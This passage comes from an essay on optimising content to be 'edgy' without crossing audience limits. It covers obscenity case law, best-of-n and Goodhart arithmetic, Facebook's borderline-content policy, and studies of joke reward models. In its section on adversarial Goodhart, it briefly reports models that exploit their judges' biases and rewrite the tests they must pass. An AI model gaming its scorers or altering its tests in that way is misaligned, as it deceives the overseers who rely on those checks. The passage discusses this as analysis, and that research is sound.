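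McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. A pupil who is learning to add two writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1002. Endlessly many other continuations would fit the numbers so far, and a formula in the pupil's head would not settle which one the pupil writes next, because the pupil could misapply it. If people can continue even this series correctly without a further rule to guide each step, they may be able to apply "cruel" consistently without one.

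*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) argues that people who think thick concepts can't be broken down must accept shapelessness, and that this commits them to a radical holism, in which a feature that supports a verdict in one case may count against it in another. They must also accept particularism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes as the view that an action's moral status depends on its particular features and not on universal principles. A particularist would consider it a mistake to write a rulebook for acceptable provocation, however long it was.

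Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) with the example of someone who hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that it saved a life and judges it right, but judges it wrong again after learning that many more people died because of it. Descriptive information changed the judgement each time. Particularists can accept the example, since it shows only that descriptive facts matter, not that they form a pattern.

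The more serious challenge is about learning. People encounter a limited number of right and wrong actions, then apply "right" and "wrong" to new cases with a good deal of agreement. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be a mystery if right actions had no descriptive pattern in common, because learners would have nothing to extend from the examples. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports their related objection that shapelessness violates a platitude about how the words we apply to things depend on what the things are like, and offers a limited defence of shapelessness against it.

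McDowell's supporters can answer that learners do find a pattern, but only by coming to understand what the evaluation is for. The dispute is hard to settle, but the charity doesn't need to settle it. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a pattern that people can learn may be too complicated to write down. Most people can recognise a friend's face, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd.

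The word "finite" also makes the premise about lists stronger than it needs to be. If a slogan has eight words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possible slogans. A table with the correct verdict on each, for one audience on one day, would be finite, so the premise is false if it covers every possible list. It is plausible if it covers only lists that somebody could write before seeing the drafts, and only those lists would help the charity.

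### Does a specification have to be a list?

In the strictest sense, specifying an objective means stating a rule that needs no further judgement. The third premise is then nearly true by definition, and the argument gives a good reason not to expect a complete rule for successful provocation. But people can also specify an objective by giving rated examples or instructing a competent judge, and neither method requires listing the features that matter.

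Suppose the charity's director rates 500 posters and a reward model learns from her ratings. The model is reliable only on posters similar to those examples. If every successful poster among the 500 showed a damaged organ, we can't tell from the ratings whether she valued the medical honesty or the gore. Both explanations fit the ratings, just as many rules fit the pupil's first few numbers, but they would give different scores to a bloody poster with no medical content. Adding a few bloody, pointless posters that the director rejected would help the model distinguish the two explanations, but adding more posters of damaged organs wouldn't.

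An instruction can avoid the list by using the evaluative word itself, as in "Reject any poster whose cruelty its message does not justify." This tells a competent person something useful, just as an employer can ask for tact without defining it. Sibley and McDowell give no reason to object, because both think people apply such words successfully without a formula. But the instruction alone doesn't settle which drafts will pass, as the dispute over "vilification" showed. If the judge is a language model, it also learned "justify" from examples, so it too may be unreliable in unfamiliar cases.

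### What the courts tried

Judges have struggled with this problem in obscenity law since the nineteenth century. They had a strong reason to want a clear rule, because people could go to prison for breaking it.

In *R v Hicklin* (1868), an English court defined obscenity by its tendency to "deprave and corrupt" people who were open to such influences and might come across the material. Many American courts adopted the test. A prosecutor could rely on isolated passages and their likely effect on the most impressionable readers, much as the British advertising regulator considered children when it ruled on the fish-hook posters. A court must decide what depravity is before it can say whether a book depraves its readers, so the test isn't purely a question of cause and effect. The test also restricted what everyone else could read in order to protect the vulnerable. In *Roth v. United States*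 (1957), the US Supreme Court replaced it with a test based on the average person, contemporary community standards and the dominant theme of the whole work.

The new test did not produce agreement, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964) soon showed. Ohio had convicted a cinema manager, Nico Jacobellis, for showing Louis Malle's *The Lovers*, in which a bored wife leaves her family for a young archaeologist. According to the opinion as reproduced by FindLaw, the state objected almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel. The film had played in about 100 of the larger American cities, and at least two leading critics had put it among the year's best.

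Six of the nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, but no majority agreed on the reason. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, Justice Brennan applied a national standard, while Justices Black and Douglas rejected censorship of any kind. Justice Stewart thought only hard-core pornography was obscene. He declined to define it, but wrote "I know it when I see it" and said this film was not hard-core pornography.

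The case gives some support to the idea that people can recognise what they can't define, since justices with incompatible theories reached the same verdict. But three other justices disagreed, and Stewart's sentence gave cinema managers no way to know how he would judge the next film. An introduction to *Roth* from Oxford University Press (2013) recounts that, from 1967, the divided justices began reversing convictions without an opinion whenever five of them, each applying his own test, thought the material was protected. This left publishers with no explanation of why they had won.

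In *Miller v. California* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court finally agreed on a test, by five votes to four. As quoted in Oyez's *Case Summary Miller v. California*, it has three parts, and a work is obscene only if it meets all of them:

- "The average person, applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, meaning a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex.
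- The work shows, "in a patently offensive way", sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

In the Miller test for obscenity, only the requirement that state law define the conduct resembles a list of plain features. As Sibley said of such lists, it can rule the label out but can't establish that it applies. A film that shows none of the listed acts can't be obscene, but showing any number of them isn't enough to make it obscene. Someone still has to decide whether the film is patently offensive and whether it has serious value.

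The test also separates two meanings of success that the argument's first premise treats as one. It considers what people in fact accept, under community standards, separately from what a work deserves, under serious value. The court confirmed in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that serious value does not depend on local opinion. Jurors have to ask whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work, so a book can be legal even in a town where it appals everyone.

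Both changes that *Miller* made to earlier law made it somewhat less certain. Teaching American History's *Miller v. California* notes that the court replaced the national standard with state and local ones, so a distributor now had to consider many standards instead of one. The court also dropped the requirement that a work be "utterly without redeeming social value" to be obscene. That rule was lenient but fairly clear, because any value at all could save a work, whereas the new test required "serious" value, which is a matter of degree.

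Justice Douglas, dissenting, called it monstrous to jail people under standards they could not understand. Justice Brennan, who had written the *Roth* opinion sixteen years earlier, concluded, dissenting in the companion case *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, that no available formula gave people fair warning of what was illegal.

Later cases support their complaint. In 1974 the Supreme Court overturned a Georgia cinema manager's conviction for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film, after the justices had watched it themselves. In October 1990, a jury in Broward County, Florida, convicted a shop owner for selling an album by the rap group 2 Live Crew. Later that month, another jury in the same county acquitted members of the group of obscenity for performing songs from it. The verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because selling an album and performing its songs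 are different acts, but a careful seller could hardly have predicted both.

*Miller* is still the controlling precedent, along with its companion case. Courts rarely abandon settled precedents, so its survival does not prove that a better rule is impossible. But people who badly wanted a definition argued for more than a century and ended up relying on an audience's standards and a judgement of merit. The charity is in an easier position than the shop owner, who learned the verdict only after selling the album, because it can show its drafts to a judge before printing them.

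### A word that moves with the line

Even a perfect rule for what is warranted would not settle what counts as "edgy." A work is edgy when it comes close to the limit of what people accept, and that limit changes. *The Lovers* contains the same scene it did when Ohio prosecuted Jacobellis for showing it, but few film clubs today would choose it for its daring. A rule that identified edgy films by the features of that scene would now select tame ones.

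Habituation is only one reason for such changes, and the line sometimes moves inwards. A comedy from the same period about a manager who chases his secretary round a desk might have seemed harmless then but seem offensive now. A single adjustment for time, such as making everything a little more explicit each year, would therefore get some subjects wrong.

It doesn't follow that "edgy" is meaningless. "Just under the speed limit" means about 29 miles an hour on many British streets and about 69 on a motorway. No single speed fits the phrase, and a council can change a limit overnight, yet a driver who knows the road and the date knows what to do. Similarly, let d(x) be how far a work x goes, and let L(A, t) be the line for an audience A at time t. The work is edgy for that audience when

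|L(A, t) − d(x)|

is small, meaning that the work falls close to the line on either side. The definition stays the same while L changes.

Suppose that the love scene scores 5 on a ten-point scale of explicitness, and that the limit was 4.5 for the Ohio judges and is 9 for a film club today. The scene is then half a point over the judges' limit and four points under the club's. "*The Lovers* is edgy" is true for the judges and false for the club, and the two statements don't conflict. People can still be wrong about either one. For example, anyone who had told Jacobellis that no Ohio court would find his film daring would have been mistaken.

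The numbers are invented, and nobody can look up an audience's line as they would a speed limit. Naming the audience and the date makes the request clear but not measurable, though this still improves the charity's brief. If the brief is "as provocative as possible", two reviewers may disagree about a draft because one is imagining students and the other is imagining parents at a bus stop. They can ask commuters in Leeds if the brief is instead "close to the limit for commuters in Leeds next March". The date has to be when the posters go up, since a scandal over another charity's advertising could move the line in the meantime.

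## How optimisation moves outputs up to the line and past it

With a brief such as "close to the limit for commuters in Leeds next March", the charity knows whose line matters, but a search can still go past that line. How often it does depends on what the search rewards and how many drafts it can try. Arithmetic with invented numbers shows how strong each effect can be.

### Keeping the boldest draft

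Suppose the transgressiveness of drafts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 2. The line is at 10, two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3% of drafts cross it, so a charity that always printed its first draft would cross the line about once in 44 attempts.

If a scorer ranks the drafts by transgressiveness, without regard to the line, and keeps the top one, the winner is acceptable only if every draft is, as in the earlier best-of-n example. With ten drafts, the chance of that is 0.977¹⁰, or about 79%, so the winner crosses the line about 21% of the time. With a hundred drafts, it crosses about 90% of the time.

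The charity might add a filter that catches 95% of violations and never rejects an acceptable draft. The chance that a given draft crosses the line and gets past the filter is 0.0228 × 0.05, or about one in 880. Any such draft would be chosen over every acceptable one. With a hundred drafts, the chance of at least one such draft is 1 − (1 − 0.00114)¹⁰⁰, or 11%. With a thousand drafts, it is 68%.

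| Number of drafts | Average transgressiveness of the winner, no filter | Winner crosses, no filter | Winner crosses, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 21% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 11.0 | 90% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | Almost 100% | 68% |

The filter lets through one violation in 20, so searching 2,000 filtered drafts is about as risky as searching 100 unfiltered ones. A charity that replaces a designer with an AI system can cancel the filter's benefit in a morning by generating 20 times as many drafts. To keep the risk at 1% with 1,000 drafts, the filter would have to catch about 99.96% of violations.

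This scorer cares about nothing except transgressiveness, and only experiments, such as those with joke scorers, can show how closely real scorers resemble it.

### Aiming at a line of unknown position

A more sensible optimiser knows that there is a line but not exactly where. Let it choose the transgressiveness t of a poster directly. It gains t if the poster stays below the line and loses L if the poster crosses, where L covers the complaints and the wasted printing. F(t) is the probability that the line lies below t, and f(t) is the corresponding density. The average payoff is

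t(1 − F(t)) − L·F(t).

Raising t by a tiny amount, dt, has two effects. With probability 1 − F(t) the poster is still acceptable, and the charity gains dt. With probability f(t)dt the line lies in the small gap that the poster has just crossed, so the charity loses the t it would have gained and pays L as well. At the best t these effects balance, so 1 − F(t) = f(t)(t + L), or

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = 1 / (t + L).

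The left side is the *hazard rate*, the risk of meeting the line at t given that the poster has reached t without meeting it. For a normal distribution, the hazard rate rises with t while the right side falls, so the two sides are equal at only one point.

Suppose the line's position is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and let L be 10. At t = 8, the density is 0.054 and the chance of still being below the line is 0.977, so the hazard rate is 0.055. The right side is 1/18, or 0.056, so the best t is about 8, and 2.3% of posters cross the line. If the standard deviation is 2, the best t drops to about 6.8, but 5.6% of posters cross.

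| What the optimiser knows about the line | L | Chosen t | Posters that cross | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 10 | Just under 10 | 0% | Almost 10 |
| Standard deviation 1 | 10 | 8.0 | 2.3% | 7.6 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 5.6% | 5.9 |
| Standard deviation 1 | 100 | 7.3 | 0.3% | 6.9 |
| Standard deviation 1 | 0 | 8.4 | 5.6% | 7.9 |
| Believes 1, but it is really 2 | 10 | 8.0 | 16% | 5.1 |

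Reducing uncertainty about the line therefore makes outputs both more daring and safer, whereas a larger penalty makes them safer but less daring. If showing sketches to commuters in Leeds cuts the charity's uncertainty from 2 points to 1, it can print bolder posters and have fewer of them banned.

Overconfidence is dangerous here. An optimiser that underestimates its uncertainty by half expects 2.3% of its posters to cross, but 16% do.

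The same formula applies when audience members have different limits, as in the earlier persuasion example. If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and D, and L is 0, the hazard rate is 1/(D − t). Setting this equal to 1/t again gives t = D/2.

F describes where the line is, and L describes how much the charity minds crossing it. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues for keeping these two kinds of information separate when training a model. The model should learn accurate probabilities, and its users should then set a threshold according to how bad they consider each kind of error. If those preferences are built into training, the model may lose distinctions that no later threshold can restore. Keeping F and L separate would also mean that a charity that becomes more nervous after a scandal could raise L without retraining the model. Gans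 allows that building the preferences into training can work better when people would struggle to use the probabilities correctly.

### Goodhart's law

The payoffs from the uncertain line also show how keeping the boldest draft affects a poster's value. Suppose an acceptable poster is worth its transgressiveness, an unacceptable one is worth −10, and the line is again at exactly 10. The average value is 5.5 for a single draft, about 6.3 for the boldest of three, 4.8 for the boldest of ten, and −8.0 for the boldest of a hundred, even though the winner's score keeps rising with the number of drafts.

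This is overoptimisation, and people often explain it by *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong version, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. The scorer in the example is exactly right about 97.7% of drafts but overrates the rest by at least 20 points, and a large search picks from those overrated drafts.

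Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the top scorer probably has both high quality and a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The charity's noise is in its estimates of how far each poster is from the line. If those estimates have a standard error of 1, about 16% of drafts that are really at 11 will appear to be below 10. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to correct, because a user who knows how noisy the scores are can discount the high ones. Aiming for 8 when the line is probably near 10 is one such discount. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no correction completely removes the gap between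 the measure and the goal, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extremes.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a search reaches outputs unlike those on which people checked the measure. One version, a *change in regime*, fits the poster problem almost exactly. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal G in terms of the measure M as

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

If a is the line and y is a large negative number, provocativeness predicts a poster's value very well up to the line but very poorly beyond it. A reward model could learn the relationship perfectly from acceptable posters and still misjudge those past the line. In the other version, the relationship doesn't change, but the model has learned too simple a form of it. If raters saw only tame posters, "bolder is better" may have fitted all their choices. Wang and colleagues describe the same danger in language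 models, where strong optimisation leads to outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data.

Noise and extremes can cause trouble even when the charity only selects from existing drafts, but *causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Perhaps the charity's wittiest copywriter also swears a lot, so posters with swearing tend to do well. Telling everyone to add swearing would then raise the measure without adding wit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better.

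*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this effect as unlikely in its experiments, because the models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, but warns that stronger models might. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were describing models that exploit their judges' biases and rewrite the tests they have to pass.

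### Edges and near neighbours

*Edge instantiation* is a hypothesis associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's page of that name defines it as the tendency of the best-scoring solution to lie at a strange extreme of what is possible. An early proposal for making AI serve human happiness was to reward it for making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because it could fit more of them if they were smaller.

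According to the article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed more generally that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. A search that optimises a poster only for provocativeness will make it untruthful, unfair to the people in it or even unrecognisable as a poster about smoking if that makes it slightly more provocative.

Edginess is an unusual case because people who ask for it do want something close to a limit, which is what an audience will accept. Optimisation instead pushes outputs towards the most extreme ones the optimiser can produce.

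Asking for a poster that is "provocative enough" may not help. Arbital describes an agent told to put at least four buckets of water in a cauldron. Any amount above four gets the same score, but the agent floods the workshop because extra water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. An optimiser that is uncertain about what counts as provocative enough has the same reason to overshoot. The target needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Another possible remedy is to limit the search itself, for example with *quantilisers*, which choose at random from the better options.

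Suppose instead that the charity bans whatever it dislikes. After the fish-hook campaign it forbids hooks. The next most provocative poster may then show a staple through a lip, and after a ban on staples, barbed wire. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, also by Yudkowsky, describes this pattern. When a penalty rules out the best-scoring option, the new best is often the most similar option that escapes the penalty. He expects the pattern under three conditions:

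- The system searches for whatever meets its criterion, so an option similar to the banned one is likely to meet it too.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a ban on the centre square is complete, because no other square works almost like the centre.
- The system has no full account of what people value, so it can't tell that the near neighbour is bad for the same reason.

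A search for provocative posters probably meets all three. Yudkowsky compares it to businesses that respond to a new law by finding the closest practice the law doesn't mention. He recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, but a charity that did this by printing only posters similar to ones it had already approved would get few daring ones.

This also explains why the filter in the first calculation might do worse than it seems. That calculation assumed that the filter's misses were random and that the generator stayed the same. If the filter consistently misses one kind of violation, such as cruelty in polite words, training the generator on the winning drafts will make it produce more of that kind. Once 20% of drafts are polite cruelty that the filter can't detect, the best of ten drafts crosses the line 89% of the time.

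In both articles, Yudkowsky was writing about advanced future systems and supported his claims with thought experiments. A present-day judge model can recognise an anti-smoking poster and would mark down one unrelated to smoking. This makes the strangest extremes less likely to win, but it has much less effect on the staple and the barbed wire, because they are good answers to the request.

### When quality peaks before the line

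Both calculations assume that a poster keeps getting better until it reaches the line. The evidence does not fully support that assumption for most of the qualities discussed so far. Broad audiences found milder jokes funnier, and visitors enjoyed the haunted house most when they were moderately afraid.

If quality peaks at 7, a scorer that measures quality correctly picks the draft closest to 7. An unacceptable draft can win only if no draft falls between 4 and 10, and about 82% of drafts fall in that range. With ten drafts, the chance that all of them miss it is less than one in ten million, and generating more drafts lowers that chance further. This holds only if the scorer has learned where the peak is. If all its training examples were below 7, it may give bolder drafts higher scores even past the peak, in which case the original probabilities apply.

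For the uncertain line, let g(t) be the gain from an acceptable poster and g′(t) its slope. The condition for the best t becomes

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = g′(t) / (g(t) + L).

The slope is zero at the peak, so the optimiser stops a little before it. If the peak is at 7 and the line is at 10 with a standard deviation of 1, even a poster at the peak would cross the line only 0.13% of the time, so the line's exact position hardly matters. With a standard deviation of 2, the poster would cross 6.7% of the time, and the charity would still have to worry about where the line is.

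The calculation also assumes that a banned poster does only harm, but the French association that withdrew its posters was pleased with the debate they had started. For a client like that, L is small, and setting L to 0 raises the best t in the earlier table to 8.4.

Researchers who simulate social media have begun to allow for such curves. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) models the engagement a post receives as a parabola in its harmfulness, with a different parabola for each user. The simulated moderators have to reduce harm while keeping activity and engagement at their unmoderated levels, which is easier if engagement peaks at low harmfulness. The parabola is an assumption, though, and the best-known claim about real engagement is that it keeps rising as posts become more harmful.

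### Facebook's borderline content

On 15 November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told reporters that people engage more with content as it approaches what the company prohibits. According to the transcript from Facebook (2018), he added that this seemed true "regardless of where we set our policy lines". In a note published the same day, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials, he wrote that the pattern holds even when people say afterwards that they don't like the content. He said it applied to almost every category, including suggestive photographs and posts that were offensive but didn't meet the company's definition of hate speech.

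The note cites "our research" but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how steep the rise was or how Facebook measured nearness to the line. The claim about moving lines has at least two possible explanations. Engagement may rise with sensationalism and be highest just below any cut-off because Facebook removes whatever lies above it. Or the rule itself may draw people to posts near the line, as forbidden things sometimes attract people. A stricter rule would make the most popular posts milder under the first explanation, but under the second, people might find the milder posts as exciting as the old ones. Data from before and after a rule change could help distinguish the two explanations.

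Zuckerberg rejected moving the line as a general solution, because creators would still have a reason to get as close to it as possible. Facebook's guidelines on graphic content already named 18 types to remove, including visible internal organs, but many posts could come close to a listed type without matching it. He proposed showing borderline posts to fewer people the more sensational they were.

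Whether this removes the incentive depends on how steeply distribution falls. A post's total engagement is the engagement per viewer multiplied by the number of viewers. If engagement per viewer doubles between 6 and 10 on the scale used above, the number of viewers has to fall by more than half over the same range, or the creator still gains by moving closer. Facebook never published the slope. In 2021 its head of integrity policy said the details would stay secret "for adversarial reasons", according to Press Gazette's *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion*. Secrecy made some sense, since a creator who knew where the penalty began could stop just short of it, but it also kept outsiders from checking whether the remedy could work.

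Later changes are easier to follow. Facebook's *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021) announced a public list of the kinds of content whose reach the company reduces. Facebook's parent company, Meta, added hostile speech to the borderline category in December 2021 and stopped demoting borderline vaccine content in June 2023, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. In October 2023 Meta removed the guideline on borderline content, explaining that it now took "a personalized ranking approach". It dropped fourteen other guidelines in July 2025.

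Meta still reduces the reach of some borderline content. Its *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, lists suggestive poses, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images, and says the company makes them less visible "for those who prefer not to see" them. In his note, Zuckerberg had also promised people control over what they saw, but the reduction was to be on by default.

Personal ranking allows for different people having different lines, which works well for swearing and gore. It does less to reduce the incentive Zuckerberg described, because a creator can still do well by going right up to the rules for viewers who don't mind. It works worst for borderline hate speech, because the people who are happy to see it are rarely the people it is about.

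### Taking offensive posts away

If offensive posts attract engagement, hiding them should reduce it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) with a browser extension that randomly hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), 742 people installed it. The researchers found that people who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. What they wrote also became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious.

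Two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who use their real names, found no such effects. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, studied 100,000 members in each. In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12%. In the trial that began in 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and hid the most toxic ones, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial significantly changed how often members visited, how much they read or how much they posted, including how many offensive posts they wrote.

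Offensive content is rare on Nextdoor, which may explain part of the difference. In the month before they joined the 2022 trial, members saw an average of about two reported offensive comments among more than 300, and removing so few may not change anyone's habits.

Neither experiment tests Zuckerberg's argument about creators. Nextdoor randomly chose which *viewers* would have a filtered feed, so an offensive author lost about the same share of readers whichever group the author was in. Comparing the groups therefore can't show how authors respond to losing readers. The filter also worked without notifying authors, who could hardly adjust to a penalty they hadn't noticed. Testing the incentive would require hiding some authors' borderline posts from everyone and letting those authors see the effect on their audience.

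A platform may have little reason to run that test. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) show that an ad-funded site can profit from content that harms its users if the content keeps them there longer. In their model, a subscription site doesn't have this incentive, because people will pay less for a service that harms them. The exception is when users join mainly because others have. They warn against treating a rise in engagement as a rise in welfare.

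### What people click on and what they say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured that gap on Twitter, now X. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten posts that the site's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked posts by how likely the user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without seeing which set each came from.

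The algorithm's choices were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24). Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75. When asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one, users favoured the algorithm's choices very slightly overall (0.06) but wanted its political choices less than the recent ones (−0.18). For political posts, at least, optimising for engagement selected more hostility than users said they wanted, which supports Zuckerberg's remark that people engage with things they say they dislike.

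The study doesn't test his whole claim, because Milli and colleagues measured anger and hostility, and a furious post can be well within a site's rules. The users they studied were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the data cover one algorithm over a few weeks.

They then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty posts by what that user had said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

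People's stated preferences are a better target than their clicks, but they protect only the person who states them. A reader who enjoys seeing opponents insulted will ask for more of it, and the opponents have no say in that reader's feed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the re-ranked feed contained far less of it and did not show readers more posts from their own side. The tie-break worked because it scored hostility directly rather than relying on readers to object.

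## What reward models and AI judges reward in jokes and images

The best-of-n calculation assumed a scorer that ranks drafts by transgressiveness alone. Real scorers are more complicated. Those that rate jokes tend to score stereotypes and insults slightly higher, but some also accept gibberish. Some that rate images give low scores to almost anything ugly or sad.

### Higher marks for harmful jokes

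In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system that searches for the funniest joke also finds harmful ones. They had six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, write five punchlines for each of 10,000 joke openings from Reddit's r/Jokes forum.

Two models rated the results for humour. One was a reward model trained to predict how many upvotes a joke had received on the forum. Dogra and colleagues report in an appendix that its predictions for unseen jokes had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real votes. The other was a judge model that labelled each joke "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious", and also labelled how stereotypical and how toxic the joke was. The reward model's averages include only the highest-scoring of the five punchlines for each opening, so this part of the study is a best-of-five search.

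| Judge's label for the joke | Average score from the reward model | Share the judge called hilarious |
|---|---|---|
| Not stereotypical | 0.834 | 69% |
| Subtly stereotypical | 0.869 | 68% |
| Strongly stereotypical | 0.891 | 81% |
| Not toxic | 0.844 | 62% |
| Mildly toxic | 0.863 | 91% |
| Severely toxic | 0.900 | 83% |

Both scorers rated the most harmful jokes higher than the harmless ones, but the effects were small. The reward model's average score rose by about 7% from the least to the most harmful label, roughly a twelfth of its typical error on a single joke. The judge's humour labels correlated weakly with its stereotype labels (0.10) and its toxicity labels (0.21).

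The published proportions imply that the judge called about 70% of all the jokes hilarious. Keeping only those would raise the share of toxic jokes from about 35% to 42%, and the share of stereotypical ones from 58% to 59%. This filter discards only about 30% of the jokes. The charity's posters, with 2.3% of drafts over the line, can illustrate what a more selective search might do. We assume that score and transgressiveness both follow bell curves, and vary only the correlation between them.

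| Number of drafts | Winner crosses, correlation 1 | Correlation 0.21 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 4% | 3% |
| 100 | 90% | 7% | 4% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 9% | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.21, choosing the best of a hundred roughly triples the risk, whereas a scorer that measured only transgressiveness would multiply it by forty. The true correlation may be higher, because labels with only three levels hide differences within each level. Training on the winners, as El and Zou did with sales pitches, repeats the selection and can add to its effect. Still, the danger from a humour scorer like this seems to be a gradual increase in transgressive jokes.

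Dogra and colleagues note that each model wrote several punchlines for the same opening, and suggest that the stereotype itself therefore causes the higher score. But the averages in the table include only the winning punchline for each opening, so they mostly compare jokes with different openings. Some openings may make both stereotypes and good jokes easier to write.

The type of stereotype also mattered. Among jokes from one model, OLMo-2 13B, those with gender stereotypes scored 0.78 on average, and those with racial stereotypes only 0.61. Jokes that didn't mention any such group scored 0.67, and jokes that mentioned one without stereotyping it scored 0.75. At least for this model, mentioning a group seems to account for much of the apparent advantage of stereotypes.

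### What the harm detectors counted

More than half of the models' punchlines produced stereotypical jokes, but this is weak evidence of what the models write for ordinary requests. Dogra and colleagues took the openings from jokes that a classifier had flagged as stereotypical, then removed any opening that was itself flagged. The remaining openings looked neutral, but all of them had originally led to a stereotype.

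The toxicity figures are harder to interpret. A hate speech classifier labeled 71% of the jokes toxic, while the judge model labeled 35% of the same jokes toxic. In a separate test, a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B labeled 82% to 83% of serious news headlines toxic, before any model had tried to make them funny. With a rate that high for ordinary headlines, its toxicity labels can't show much about jokes. The rate may reflect the headlines' subjects, which often include crimes and wars.

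This affects how to read another of the study's results. The researchers asked two models to complete the jokes "without being offensive".

| Model | Stereotypical, ordinary prompt | Stereotypical, inoffensive prompt | Toxic, ordinary prompt | Toxic, inoffensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | 61% | 52% | 48% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 44% | 27% | 26% |

Stereotypes became less common, while toxicity hardly changed. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful humour is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes, and that for many openings a model has no likely ending that is both funny and harmless. Results from the OLMo models offer some support, since strongly stereotyped punchlines were slightly more predictable for them than other punchlines, though the researchers acknowledge that stereotypes may be predictable in any text. But measured toxicity would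 also stay the same if the judge were flagging harmless jokes about touchy subjects, because an instruction to be inoffensive wouldn't change those jokes. Someone would have to read the flagged jokes to tell which explanation is right.

### What people found funny

The headline test paired satirical headlines from three older models with people's judgements of whether each was funny, so it is the part of the study closest to measuring what an audience wants.

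| Model | Stereotypical, among funny headlines | Stereotypical, among unfunny | Toxic, among funny | Toxic, among unfunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 20% | 16% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 9% | 87% | 85% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 24% | 15% | 79% | 77% |

For all three models, the headlines that people found funny were more often stereotypical than the unfunny ones. Funny headlines were also slightly more often toxic for two models, but less often toxic for ChatGPT-3.5. The sample was only 275 headlines. Across the three models, 25 of the 117 funny headlines were stereotypical (21%), compared with 21 of the 158 unfunny ones (13%), a difference small enough to be chance. The toxicity rates were 85% for funny headlines and 84% for unfunny ones.

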